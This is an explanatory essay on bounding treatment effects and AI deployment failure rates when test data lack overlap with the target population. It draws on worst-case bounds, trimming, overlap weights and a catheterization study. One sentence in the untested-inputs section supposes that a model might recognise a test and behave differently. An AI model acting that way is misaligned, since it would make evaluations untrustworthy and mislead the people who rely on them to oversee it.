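# Partial identification and extrapolation when overlap fails

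## What overlap means and what is lost without it

A study needs overlap to support a conclusion about its whole target population. Overlap means that every kind of case in that population had a positive chance of appearing in the data under the treatment or policy in question. Epidemiologists usually call this condition positivity. Economists often call it common support, where the support of a data source is the set of cases it can produce. A drug study has overlap if patients of every kind had some chance of taking the drug and some chance of not taking it. If doctors never prescribe the drug to pregnant women, overlap fails because there is no record of how pregnant women fared on the drug, and a conclusion about all patients requires that information.

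Data without overlap can still support conclusions. Partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed from 1989 onwards, identifies the answers that remain possible when the data and assumptions do not determine a single one. Extrapolation gives a narrower range or a single answer, but requires an assumption that links the cases in the data to those outside it. The same problem arises when a company tests an AI model on one collection of inputs and then releases it for use on another.

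### Potential outcomes and the three standard assumptions

In research on treatment effects, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and researchers observe only one of them. The most common estimand, or quantity researchers set out to learn, is the average treatment effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference between the two outcomes across the target population. The variable A is the treatment a patient got (1 or 0), and X is the set of characteristics, or covariates, that researchers measured beforehand. The propensity score e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x gets the treatment.

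Half of the potential outcomes are always missing, so the data need help from assumptions. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, state the usual three. Consistency means that the outcome on record is the potential outcome for the treatment the patient got, Y = Y(A). No unmeasured confounding means that, among patients with the same X, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. Overlap means that 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x in the population. Under these assumptions,

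E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[ E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X) ].

The right-hand side contains only observable quantities. It compares treated with untreated patients of the same kind, then averages these comparisons, weighting each kind by its share of the population.

All three assumptions can fail. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this with heart transplants. If doctors prefer to transplant hearts into non-smokers and nobody recorded who smokes, transplant patients would have done better even without the transplant, so comparing them with other patients is misleading. Researchers cannot rule this out from the data, because checking would require the missing outcomes. Overlap is sometimes easier to check, because researchers can count the treated and untreated patients of each kind. It also matters only for covariates that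 the comparison has to adjust for. If eye colour has no bearing on survival, for example, it doesn't matter whether blue-eyed patients had a chance of a transplant.

### A group with nobody to compare

Hernán and Robins divide their patients into those in critical condition and the rest, and take death within five years as the outcome. In their data 75% of the critical patients and 50% of the others get a transplant, so each group contains some patients with a new heart and some without. Now let the doctors transplant a heart into every critical patient. The average effect depends on the risk of death had nobody received a transplant, which the formula builds up as follows:

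risk without transplant = P(critical) × (risk among critical patients without a transplant) + P(not critical) × (risk among other patients without a transplant).

Suppose that 60% of patients are critical, and that 25% of the non-critical patients without a transplant die. The sum becomes 0.60 × (0 deaths / 0 patients) + 0.40 × 0.25, which is undefined because it includes zero divided by zero. Critical patients would have faced some definite risk without a transplant, but the data contain no critical patients who went without one, so there is nobody from whom to estimate it.

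Software can still produce an estimate when overlap fails. Many analysts use inverse probability weighting, which counts each patient 1/p times, where p is the probability of the treatment that the patient got. No division by zero occurs, because nobody in the data got a treatment they had no chance of getting. *Causal Inference* shows that the weighted average then converges on the covered patients' share of the answer and leaves out the rest. In the example, that share is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%, the same result as if no critical patient ever died without a transplant. The matching figure for transplants includes the critical patients, so the difference between the two figures compares different groups of people and has no causal meaning.

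Statisticians call the resulting problem a failure of identification. Data and assumptions point-identify an estimand if unlimited data would determine its exact value. They partially identify it if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. The identified set contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes identification problems from the problem of a small sample. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not an identification problem, which requires a different and better kind of data. She also repeats Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable. The temptation to do so is strongest where overlap fails, because a model with strong enough assumptions will always produce an answer.

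### Structural and practical violations

In a structural violation, some group's probability of receiving a treatment is exactly zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke, who are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. If hospitals follow the guidelines, a registry will never record how these patients respond to the drugs, however long it runs. In a practical violation, the probability is positive but tiny. Unlimited data would reveal the treatment's effect, but any real sample contains few informative cases or none.

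Deterministic and stochastic violations, as Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) call them in *Positivity*, may produce the same sample. They construct a sample of 246 people in four groups, one of which has 15 members, all of whom took the action under study. In one version of the example, people in this group could not have done otherwise. In another, each had a 1% chance of not taking the action, and the sample happened to include no exceptions. They call this second version unlucky, but all 15 would take the action 86% of the time (0.99 to the power of 15). For a 95% chance of seeing even one exception, the group would need about 300 members, and the whole sample nearly 5,000. Researchers cannot tell from the counts alone whether a larger sample would eventually include an exception, so they have to draw on knowledge of how people came to take the action.

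Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients with a known allergy by mistake, so the probability of treatment is not strictly zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. They leave it to subject knowledge to judge whether such mistakes are likely enough to use, and whether the comparison is of any practical interest. Few people would probably want to base a treatment policy on a small number of mistakes.

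Even when the data contain a few cases, each one gets a lot of weight. If patients of some kind have a 1% chance of treatment, each treated patient of that kind represents a hundred, and one unusual recovery can shift the whole estimate. The smallest variance an estimator can achieve depends on the variance of the outcome under treatment for each kind of patient, divided by the propensity score. A score of 0.5 therefore doubles that kind's contribution, and a score of 0.01 multiplies it by a hundred. Many methods therefore require strict overlap, which means that for some fixed number η above zero, every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η.

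### Why many covariates make overlap hard

Researchers who worry about unmeasured confounding usually respond by measuring more covariates. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this makes overlap harder to satisfy. The more that is recorded about each patient, the better one can predict who gets the treatment, and where the prediction is perfect there is no overlap.

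The effect builds up quickly from small differences. Suppose that half of all patients get a treatment, and that researchers record a number of unrelated yes/no characteristics, each present in 66% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones. Having one of them multiplies a patient's odds of treatment by 1.32, and lacking it multiplies them by 0.68. A typical untreated patient has half of the recorded characteristics. Such a patient had a 37% chance of treatment if researchers record ten characteristics, and less than a 0.5% chance if they record a hundred. With a hundred, there are very few patients whose treatment was hard to predict.

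D'Amour and colleagues prove general versions of this. Under strict overlap, no method of guessing a patient's treatment from the covariates can be right more than 1 − η of the time. If the best possible method is right with probability q, the share of the population whose propensity score lies between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − q)/η. When q is 0.99 and η is 0.1, that share is at most a tenth. Their main theorem shows that, as covariates accumulate, strict overlap forces the average gap between the treated and untreated means of a covariate towards zero, unless the covariates are so strongly correlated that they amount to a few underlying factors. In his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding calls this a strong requirement for observational studies with many covariates. A larger sample does not help, because these results describe the population.

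Overlap in a few of the covariates is enough if treatment depends only on those few and they account for all the confounding. But a researcher who added a hundred covariates for fear of missing something has little basis for assuming the second condition.

### The covered and the uncovered part

Every method for dealing with missing overlap starts from the same piece of arithmetic. Call the part of the target population where overlap holds well enough to estimate outcomes the covered region, and the remainder the uncovered region. Then

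average outcome = P(covered) × (average in the covered region) + P(uncovered) × (average in the uncovered region).

The data give the two shares and the average in the covered region, but not the average in the uncovered region. Molinari recounts that Manski used this split in 1989 for a survey that asked how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later. Interviewers could find only some of the original sample again, so the survey gave the average outcome for the people they found but only the number of people they could not find.

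A treatment effect requires a separate split for each potential outcome. The average of Y(1) lacks coverage where the propensity score is at or near zero, and the average of Y(0) lacks it where the score is at or near one. If doctors give every critical patient a new heart, for example, only the risk without a transplant has an uncovered part. With practical violations, the analyst also has to choose where coverage ends. Susmann and colleagues set a threshold c and count patients with a propensity score of c or less as uncovered for Y(1). A higher threshold gives a steadier estimate for the covered region but makes the uncovered region larger.

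The methods differ in how they handle the missing average. Researchers can let it take any value within the outcome's possible range, leave it out and claim less, constrain it using the outcomes of similar cases, estimate it with a model, or vary an assumption about it and see when the conclusion no longer holds. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe several common responses as a trade in which researchers move away from their original question to one that the data can answer.

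### From patients to policies and trained models

The same split applies to evaluating a rule for choosing actions. In off-policy evaluation, analysts have records from one policy, such as a website's old rule for picking articles for its readers, and want to know how well a different policy would have done. The standard method weights each record by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never took, the denominator is zero and the required weight is infinite. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, therefore write the value of the new policy as the sum of a contribution from the region where the old policy took the action with positive probability and one from the region where it never did. Occasionally taking every action under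 the old policy would have avoided the problem, but that may be unethical or unaffordable when some actions are dangerous or very costly.

For a trained AI model, the two populations are collections of inputs. The test distribution describes the inputs on which developers evaluate the model, and the deployment distribution describes those it meets in use. Let the outcome be 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 if it does not, so that the average outcome in deployment is the failure rate. The density ratio

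w(x) = (probability of input x in deployment) / (probability of input x in testing)

plays the part of the weights. If an input is three times as common in use as in testing, each test result on it should count three times. Where w is finite everywhere, the weighted average of the test results gives the deployment failure rate, provided that the model fails on a given input equally often in both settings. Where an input occurs in use and never in testing, w is infinite, and there is no test result to put the weight on. Strict overlap is the same requirement in other words: D'Amour and colleagues show that it is equivalent to upper and lower limits on such a ratio, taken between treated and untreated patients. With half the patients treated and η at 0.1, the ratio must stay between 1/9 and 9. Their result about guessing carries over as well. If a program can tell test inputs from real ones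 almost without error, little of the deployment distribution has good coverage.

Models differ from patients, most importantly because testers can choose a model's inputs. Inputs such as free text also rarely repeat exactly, so a developer has to group them into kinds and assume that the tested inputs of each kind represent the untested ones. Zivich and colleagues make the same point about merging groups of patients to eliminate an empty group, which works only if the merged groups are alike in the way that matters.

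### A running example

A developer has tested a model on kinds of input that make up 95% of what it will meet in deployment. On those kinds, weighted as they occur in use, it fails 0.1% of the time. The other 5% of deployment consists of kinds of input that no test included, and nobody knows anything about how the model behaves on them. To keep sampling error out of the way, take the 95% and the 0.1% as exact. Writing u for the failure rate on the untested kinds, the overall failure rate is

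0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × u = 0.00095 + 0.05u.

The tested kinds of input contribute 95 failures per 100,000 uses. More testing on those kinds could make this figure as precise as the developer wants, but it would provide no information about u.

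## Worst-case bounds from limits on the outcome

A developer who knows nothing about how a model behaves on untested inputs still knows that its failure rate there lies between 0% and 100%. Worst-case bounds rely on limits of this kind. Charles Manski holds that researchers should report what follows from the data and from assumptions they can credibly defend, even if the result is only a range. *Bounds Estimation*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the same advice more bluntly, saying that a range is better than precisely estimated nonsense. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, because readers have less reason to believe them.

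*Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, contrasts two ways of handling a missing average. An analyst can assume that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, which determines the average exactly but requires certainty about the assumption. Or the analyst can assume only that the average lies between a lowest and a highest value, which is easier to justify. The easiest limits to justify come from the definition of the outcome. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average for any group of patients must lie between 0 and 1.

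### The range when confounding is possible too

Manski (1989), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, and James Robins, working independently, used these limits to bound a treatment effect without assuming either overlap or the absence of unmeasured confounding. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of patients who got the treatment. Then

E[Y(1)] = p × E[Y | A = 1] + (1 − p) × E[Y(1) | A = 0].

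The last term is the average outcome that untreated patients would have had with the treatment, and no data exist on it. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives a range of width 1 − p for E[Y(1)]. The same argument gives a range of width p for E[Y(0)], because no data exist on how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. The effect is lowest when E[Y(1)] is lowest and E[Y(0)] is highest, and it is highest in the opposite case. The range for the effect therefore has width (1 − p) + p = 1.

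Suppose that 40% of patients get a treatment, and that 70% of them survive, compared with 60% of the others. The survival rate if everyone got the treatment lies between 0.28 and 0.88, and the rate if nobody did lies between 0.36 and 0.76. The effect is therefore between −0.48 and 0.52. Without any data, it could be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data halve the range.

The range also always includes zero, because the data can never rule out that the treatment made no difference to any patient. On these assumptions alone, no study can show that a treatment has an effect. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires an assumption about how patients came to get the treatment, or about what the treatment can do.

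### The range when only overlap fails

Susmann and colleagues keep the assumption of no unmeasured confounding and give up only overlap. They object that trimming, the usual response to missing overlap, abandons the original question by dropping the cases without overlap. Their non-overlap bounds use the data where there is overlap and assume the worst case elsewhere.

With their threshold c, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5, Y(1) is uncovered at propensity scores of c or less and Y(0) at scores of 1 − c or more. Write m₁(x) and m₀(x) for the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients with characteristics x, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The data determine

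ψ(c) = E[ m₁(X) × 1{e(X) > c} ] − E[ m₀(X) × 1{e(X) < 1 − c} ].

The average effect differs from ψ(c) by two missing pieces. Patients with very low scores are missing from the average of Y(1), and including them would add something between 0 and their share of the population. Patients with very high scores are missing from the average of Y(0), and including them would subtract something between 0 and their share. Hence

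ψ(c) − P(e(X) ≥ 1 − c) ≤ E[Y(1) − Y(0)] ≤ ψ(c) + P(e(X) ≤ c).

The width of the bounds is the sum of the two shares, which is the share of the population without overlap. Susmann and colleagues call the derivation straightforward but know of no earlier version.

In the transplant example, 60% of patients are critical and all of them get a transplant. The risk of death without a transplant is 0.10 plus 0.60 times the critical patients' unknown risk, so it lies between 0.10 and 0.70. If two-thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the others die after a transplant, the risk with one is 0.50. The effect on the risk of death is then between −0.20 and 0.40. Inverse probability weighting would converge to 0.40, the value in this range least favourable to transplants.

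This range can exclude zero, unlike Manski's, because treated and untreated patients of the same kind are comparable in the covered region, so a difference between them must come from the treatment. The lower end is above zero when ψ(c) is greater than the share of patients with very high scores, and the upper end is below zero when ψ(c) is less than minus the share with very low scores. If 3% of patients almost always get the treatment, 2% almost never do, and ψ(c) is 0.05, the effect is between 0.02 and 0.07. With the same ψ(c) and 10% of patients in each group, the effect would be between −0.05 and 0.15, and its sign would be unknown.

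### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold narrows the worst-case part of the range but makes the estimate for the covered region noisier. Susmann and colleagues show this trade-off in an upper bound on the width of the confidence interval. The sampling-error part of that bound includes 1/(2c) under a square root, where c is the threshold. This term is 10 when c is 0.05 and 500 when c is 0.001.

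Every threshold gives a range that contains the true effect, so an analyst can try many and keep the narrowest. Without a correction, this would make a 95% interval miss the true effect more than 5% of the time, because the narrowest interval may be where it is by chance. Susmann and colleagues therefore simulate how far the estimates at all the thresholds could stray at once, and widen every interval accordingly. With 162 combinations of settings, this raised the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 2.1, which seems a small increase in width in exchange for not having to guess the right threshold in advance.

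A sharp threshold also means that a tiny error in a patient's estimated score can change the result abruptly, because a patient just above c counts fully as covered and one just below doesn't count at all. Standard formulas for confidence intervals need quantities that change smoothly, so Susmann and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at a score of c to 1 at c + γ, where γ is a small number the analyst picks. For a patient 70% of the way up the ramp, the estimated outcome gets 70% of the weight and the worst case gets 30%. The ramp never rises above the original step, so no patient counts as more covered than before, and the smoothed range always contains the sharp one. A smaller γ reduces the extra width but increases the sampling error.

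### Simulations and the catheterization study

To test the bounds, Susmann and colleagues simulated data with a true effect of about 0.227. One in ten simulated people had a characteristic that pushed their propensity score close to 0 or 1. They compared the bounds with a doubly robust estimator, a standard method that combines a model of who gets the treatment with a model of the outcome. The table gives the results over 5,000 datasets of each size. An effect counts as detected if the 95% interval excluded zero.

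| People per dataset | Mean width, bounds | Mean width, doubly robust | Effect detected, bounds | Effect detected, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 34% | 51% |
| 250 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 77% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 98% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 100% | 57% |

The standard method's average interval got wider with more data. A larger sample is more likely to include someone who received a treatment they had less than a 1% chance of receiving, and one such person can make the interval very wide. In datasets of 100 people selected to include at least one such person, the bounds detected the effect 49% of the time and the standard method detected it 3% of the time. These datasets are the standard method's worst cases, so the table is a fairer comparison. In the table, the standard method performs better at the smallest sample size.

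Both methods also used correctly specified models, which a real analyst can't count on. In a second simulation, Susmann and colleagues instead used random forests, a flexible machine-learning method. Where extreme propensity scores were common, the standard interval again failed to shrink as the sample grew.

The main application is right heart catheterization, a procedure that measures heart function directly in critically ill patients. The data cover 5,735 patients at five US medical centres, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. The outcome is survival at 30 days, and there are 72 covariates. The doubly robust interval ran from −1 to 1, so it excluded no possible effect. The narrowest interval from the bounds ran from −0.10 to −0.03, which means that catheterization lowered survival by 3 to 10 percentage points. The bounds worked well here because very few patients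 had propensity scores near 0 or 1.

The bounds don't always work this well. Susmann and colleagues also reanalysed data on whether legislators of different races answered an email. The uncovered group was relatively large, and the bounds gave an interval from −0.34 to 0.40, somewhat wider than the standard one.

### Pooling a little information

Each patient's propensity score is hard to estimate well with 72 covariates. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (Lee and Weidner, 2021) proposes bounds that remain valid without a good estimate. The bounds assume no unmeasured confounding and an outcome with known limits.

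Suppose two patients have the same covariates, and we want to bound the average outcome with treatment for such patients. Manski's method uses the worst case for each patient who went untreated. Lee and Weidner use it only if both patients went untreated. If one was treated, they use that patient's outcome for both. This is valid because who got the treatment had nothing to do with how either patient would fare. When each patient has a 30% chance of treatment, the worst case gets a weight of 49% (0.7 squared) instead of 70%.

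A guess at the propensity score can narrow the range further. With pairs of patients, an outcome between 0 and 1, a guess g and a true score e, the range for the average outcome with treatment has width

((g − e) / g)².

A correct guess of the score reduces the width to zero. A guess of 0.4 when the true score is 0.3 gives a width of about 0.06. A bad guess can make the range wider than Manski's, but the range is still valid. If the true score is zero, the width is 1 whatever the guess, because nobody of that kind ever got the treatment. Larger groups of patients give narrower ranges when the guess is roughly right.

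Lee and Weidner apply this to the catheterization data to estimate the effect on patients who had the procedure. Manski's bounds on this effect are about −0.66 and 0.31. When Lee and Weidner pool information from up to three patients at a time and use the overall share of catheterized patients as the guess, they get a range from −0.077 to −0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.117 to −0.006. This agrees with Susmann and colleagues' result for all patients. But both analyses assume no unmeasured confounding, and Lee and Weidner note that other economists suspect catheterized patients differed from the rest in unrecorded ways.

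Susmann and colleagues object that these bounds depend on relaxing consistency, and that under the usual consistency assumption they are no better than Manski's. The objection as stated looks mistaken. Lee and Weidner assume consistency when they define the observed outcome as the potential outcome for the treatment the patient got, and the argument about pairs works under that definition.

Lee and Weidner's bounds reduce to Manski's when no two patients share the same covariates, as was the case in the catheterization data. They therefore sorted patients into clusters of about ten and treated those in a cluster as if they were identical. They leave a full justification to future work, and the results depend on cluster size and the guessed propensity score. With clusters of about five, the estimated lower end came out above the upper end, which they read as a sign of possible bias. With clusters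 of ten and a cautious guess of zero for the propensity score, the range ran from −0.188 to 0.020 and no longer excluded zero. The narrow range therefore needs an extra assumption about how similar the patients in a cluster are.

### The untested 5%

The developer's problem is simpler, because it involves a single average. The overall failure rate is 0.00095 + 0.05u, and u lies between 0 and 1, so

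0.095% ≤ overall failure rate ≤ 5.095%.

The bounds are five percentage points apart, which is the share of deployment that no test included. In 100,000 uses, the model will fail between 95 and 5,095 times on average. A model at either end of this range would have produced the same test results.

Even this range assumes that the model fails on the tested kinds of input as often in use as in testing. A developer might doubt that, perhaps because the model might recognise a test and behave differently. The developer is then in the position of a researcher who allows for unmeasured confounding, and given only the test results, the failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

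A range of five percentage points can still be enough to answer some questions. If the model would replace a system that fails 6% of the time, it would reduce failures even in the worst case, but if the old system fails 2% of the time, the range does not determine which is better.

### Are such ranges too wide to use?

Many people are disappointed when they first see these bounds. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, a tutorial that uses a job-training programme as its example, calls a range of width 1 useless for policy. That seems right for a manager who has to decide whether to expand the programme.

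Every value in a worst-case range is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Narrowing the range requires a further assumption, which the analyst has to defend. In the catheterization data, the result can depend heavily on which assumption the analyst picks. If doctors were sure the procedure never harms anyone, the Manski range would shrink to between 0 and 0.31, without any assumption about confounding. Lee and Weidner instead assumed no unmeasured confounding and got a range from −0.077 to −0.039.

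These two ranges have no value in common. Either assumption could sound reasonable for a diagnostic procedure, and a reader who saw only one result would not know that the assumption determined the sign of the effect. The range from −0.66 to 0.31 is less satisfying, but it includes both negative and positive effects, which shows that the sign depends on the assumption.

I think this reply successfully defends the method, but it doesn't make a wide range more useful. Doctors still have to decide whether to use the catheter, and the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, so they need either a defensible assumption or a rule for deciding with only a range.

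### Where the bounds give nothing

The method requires an upper limit on the outcome. A failure rate has one, but the harm from a failure, measured in money for example, may not. Without a limit, the average outcome in the uncovered region could be arbitrarily large, so the range has no upper end, however small that region is.

Susmann and colleagues point out that a limit on the average loss in the region without data would be enough. If losses are never negative, and the probability of a loss greater than t is below 1/t² for every t above some positive number b, the average loss is at most b + 1/b. But evidence that extreme losses become rare this quickly has to come from elsewhere, because the region has no data. Evidence that a model cannot cause more than a certain amount of harm would also provide an upper bound, though it might be too high to help. If the worst possible failure costs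 $10 million and 5% of uses are untested, the upper bound on the average loss is at least $500,000 per use.

The bounds also fail when the tolerable risk is much smaller than the untested share of deployment, because the upper bound can never be lower than that share. Suppose the developer will accept at most one failure in a million uses. With 5% of deployment untested, the upper bound is about 51,000 times that limit. Extending the tests to cover all but 0.5% of deployment would take a lot of work, and the upper bound would still be at least 5,000 times the limit. To meet the limit with worst-case bounds, the tests would have to cover all but a millionth of deployment, and the developer would have to know the deployment distribution well enough to be sure of that coverage.

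## Restricting the claim to the covered region

Worst-case bounds answer the original question with a range. Researchers who want a precise answer can instead restrict their claim to cases like those in the data. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) gives the example of a chemotherapy for breast cancer that no patient with stage I cancer had received. The clinicians redefined the study population as patients with stage II to IV cancer, so the study made no claim about stage I.

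With dozens of covariates, the uncovered region rarely has such a simple description. Researchers therefore usually define it by the propensity score.

### Trimming

Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*, found that two people with extreme scores dominated an estimate in data on American 401(k) retirement plans. Both were ineligible for a plan, although people with their characteristics were almost always eligible, and they received weights of about 31 and 98. The standard estimate implied that joining a plan reduced people's net financial assets by $13,042. A corrected estimate, which removes the direct influence of such people, implied a gain of $8,864.

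Trimming drops everyone whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. With a cutoff α, the estimand becomes

E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | α ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − α ],

the average effect among patients whose chance of treatment was between α and 1 − α. Researchers often chose the cutoff informally until Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, derived the one that gives the most precise estimate. They published the method as *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009).

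Suppose that outcomes vary equally among all kinds of patients. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to

(average of 1/[e(X)(1 − e(X))] among the patients kept) / (share of patients kept).

Dropping patients reduces the share kept, which raises the variance. But a patient with a score of 0.5 contributes 4 to the average and one with a score of 0.01 contributes about 101, so dropping extreme patients also reduces the numerator. The two effects balance where

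1/[α(1 − α)] = 2 × (average of 1/[e(X)(1 − e(X))] among the patients kept).

Keeping a patient improves precision as long as that patient's term is less than twice the average. If nobody's term exceeds twice the average, keeping everyone is best.

The cutoff that minimizes variance depends on how the propensity scores are distributed. Crump and colleagues computed it for a range of distributions, from U-shaped to bell-shaped, and found that a fixed cutoff of 0.1 never gave a variance more than 1.04 times the minimum. A cutoff of 0.01 could do considerably worse. The popular rule of keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 comes from this calculation. It is a convenient approximation to the most precise choice and has no medical or economic meaning. Because the rule uses only covariates and treatments, researchers can settle the sample before they look at any outcomes, which stops them from picking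 the patients who give the result they want.

Trimming can discard most of a study's sample. Crump and colleagues apply their method to a well-known dataset that compares 185 trainees in a job-training programme with 2,490 people from a national survey. In the year before the programme, the trainees earned about $1,500 on average and the survey group about $19,000. The best cutoff was 0.066, which left 312 of the 2,675 people.

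### Overlap weights

A trimming cutoff creates the same abrupt jump as the sharp threshold in the non-overlap bounds. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) instead uses weights that decline gradually. Each patient's weight is the probability of the treatment they did not get, 1 − e(x) for treated patients and e(x) for untreated ones. A treated patient with a 1% chance of treatment has a weight of 100 under inverse probability weighting, but 0.99 under this method.

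Among patients with characteristics x, a share e(x) got the treatment and each has weight 1 − e(x), while a share 1 − e(x) did not and each has weight e(x). The two groups have the same total weight, e(x)(1 − e(x)), so the comparison between them is fair. The estimand is

E[ e(X)(1 − e(X)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ] / E[ e(X)(1 − e(X)) ].

The overlap-weighted average effect gives the most weight to patients whom doctors are evenly split on treating. A patient with a propensity score of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one with a score of 0.01, and patients with a score of exactly 0 or 1 get no weight. If outcomes vary equally among all kinds of patients, the estimated effect has the smallest large-sample variance that any weights can achieve while giving the treated and untreated groups the same covariate distribution.

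Crump and colleagues had derived the same weights, but regarded them only as a fallback for when the effect in the population of interest could not be estimated reliably. Li and colleagues argue that the weighted population is interesting in its own right, because it consists mostly of the kinds of patients who currently receive each treatment in substantial numbers. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) extends both methods, with a continuous family of such weights and a trimming rule that also allows for differences in how much outcomes vary.

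### Incremental interventions

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, keeps the whole population and changes the treatment policy. Instead of comparing treatment for everyone with treatment for nobody, Kennedy asks what would happen if every patient's odds of treatment changed by a factor δ. The new probability of treatment is

q(x) = δe(x) / (δe(x) + 1 − e(x)).

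With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance becomes 60% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A chance of 0% or 100% stays as it is. If m₁(x) and m₀(x) are again the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients with characteristics x, the average outcome under the new policy is

E[ q(X) m₁(X) + (1 − q(X)) m₀(X) ].

Where nobody gets the treatment, m₁ is unknown but has zero weight, so the formula does not require overlap. It measures an effect on the whole population, but only patients who could have been either treated or untreated contribute to that effect.

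Such gradual changes are often more realistic than treating everyone. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) considers whether behavioural health services prevent people on probation from being rearrested. Some people have to attend as a condition of their probation, and others are very unlikely to go. A policy that makes everyone attend is hard to imagine, but help with transport costs could raise the odds of attendance.

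Kennedy concedes that these effects are more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would change as treatment became more common, but are less useful for recommending who should get it. A large δ also brings back the original difficulty. With δ = 100, a patient with a 1% chance of treatment would have a 50% chance, and the estimate would again depend heavily on the few such patients who got the treatment.

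### Four answers from one hospital

An invented hospital shows how much the choice of estimand can matter.

| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Chance of treatment | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Weaker | 40% | 20% | +5 points |
| Frail | 20% | 2% | −40 points |

The average effect across all patients is −2 percentage points. Trimming at 0.1 drops the frail patients and gives +7.5 points. Overlap weighting almost excludes them and gives +6.9 points. Doubling everyone's odds of treatment would raise survival by 0.8 points.

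All four figures are correct, but they are answers to different questions. The example is extreme, but the pattern is common. Doctors rarely treat patients whom they expect the treatment to harm, so the patients whom researchers leave out may be the ones for whom the effect differs most.

### Does this move the goalposts?

Critics say that restricting the claim moves the goalposts by changing the question, a phrase Crump and colleagues used in their own title. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, consider policies such as reducing everyone's exposure to pesticides by 20%. If the reduction would give some people a mix of exposures unlike anything in the data, researchers can apply it only to the others, but they are then evaluating a different policy. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint, that researchers who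 cannot estimate the parameter they want settle for one they can. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that results for a restricted population may have less influence on policymakers, who are interested in a different population.

It can also be hard to tell whom the result is about. "Patients with estimated scores between 0.1 and 0.9" means something only to someone who has the fitted model. Susmann and colleagues note that how to describe this group is still an active area of research. Bonvini and colleagues point out that the group also depends on the sample, because researchers have to estimate the scores. It also depends on how doctors choose treatments, so two hospitals with identical patients but different treatment habits would have different groups. D'Amour and colleagues expect researchers to need trimming more often as they record more covariates, which also makes the group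 harder to describe.

Crump and colleagues reply that many randomised experiments use unrepresentative groups to get precise results, and that researchers value these results anyway. Knowing that a drug harms some group is useful even if its average effect on everyone is unknown. They also recommend reporting the precise estimate alongside the imprecise one for the whole population, never in its place. Li and colleagues question whether the original goal was the right one, because switching every patient from one treatment to another is rarely conceivable in medicine, especially if doctors know that the treatment harms certain patients.

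These replies are convincing when the decision can be limited to the people the claim covers. In the invented hospital, an effect of +7.5 points is a good reason to treat more of the strong and weaker patients, as long as doctors continue to avoid treating the frail. It would be a bad reason to treat everyone, because the estimate doesn't cover the frail.

Researchers can make this mistake themselves by trimming the sample and then treating the result as an estimate of the original effect. Ma and colleagues simulated this with a doubly robust estimator, which normally works if either its treatment model or its outcome model is correct. In their simulation, only the treatment model was correct. Without trimming, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time. Coverage fell to 71% with a trimming cutoff of 0.05 and to 34% with a cutoff of 0.1. Researchers who are still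 interested in the original effect can use non-overlap bounds, or they can vary an assumption about the dropped patients, as *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) proposes.

Bonvini and colleagues show that the restriction to the covered region can be part of the policy. One rule treats every patient with a score between α and 1 − α and leaves the usual treatment in place for everyone else. A second rule withholds treatment from the same middle group and also leaves everyone else's treatment unchanged. The difference in average outcomes across the whole population is the share of patients in the middle group times the trimmed effect, or 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 points in the invented hospital. This is a claim about all patients, but it requires no data on treating the frail.

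### Systems that decline unfamiliar inputs

A developer can build the same kind of limit into an AI system. A filter passes the model only inputs that resemble the tested ones and sends the rest to a person or an older system. Computer scientists call this abstention, or selective classification. If the filter works, the restricted claim covers everything the model does in deployment.

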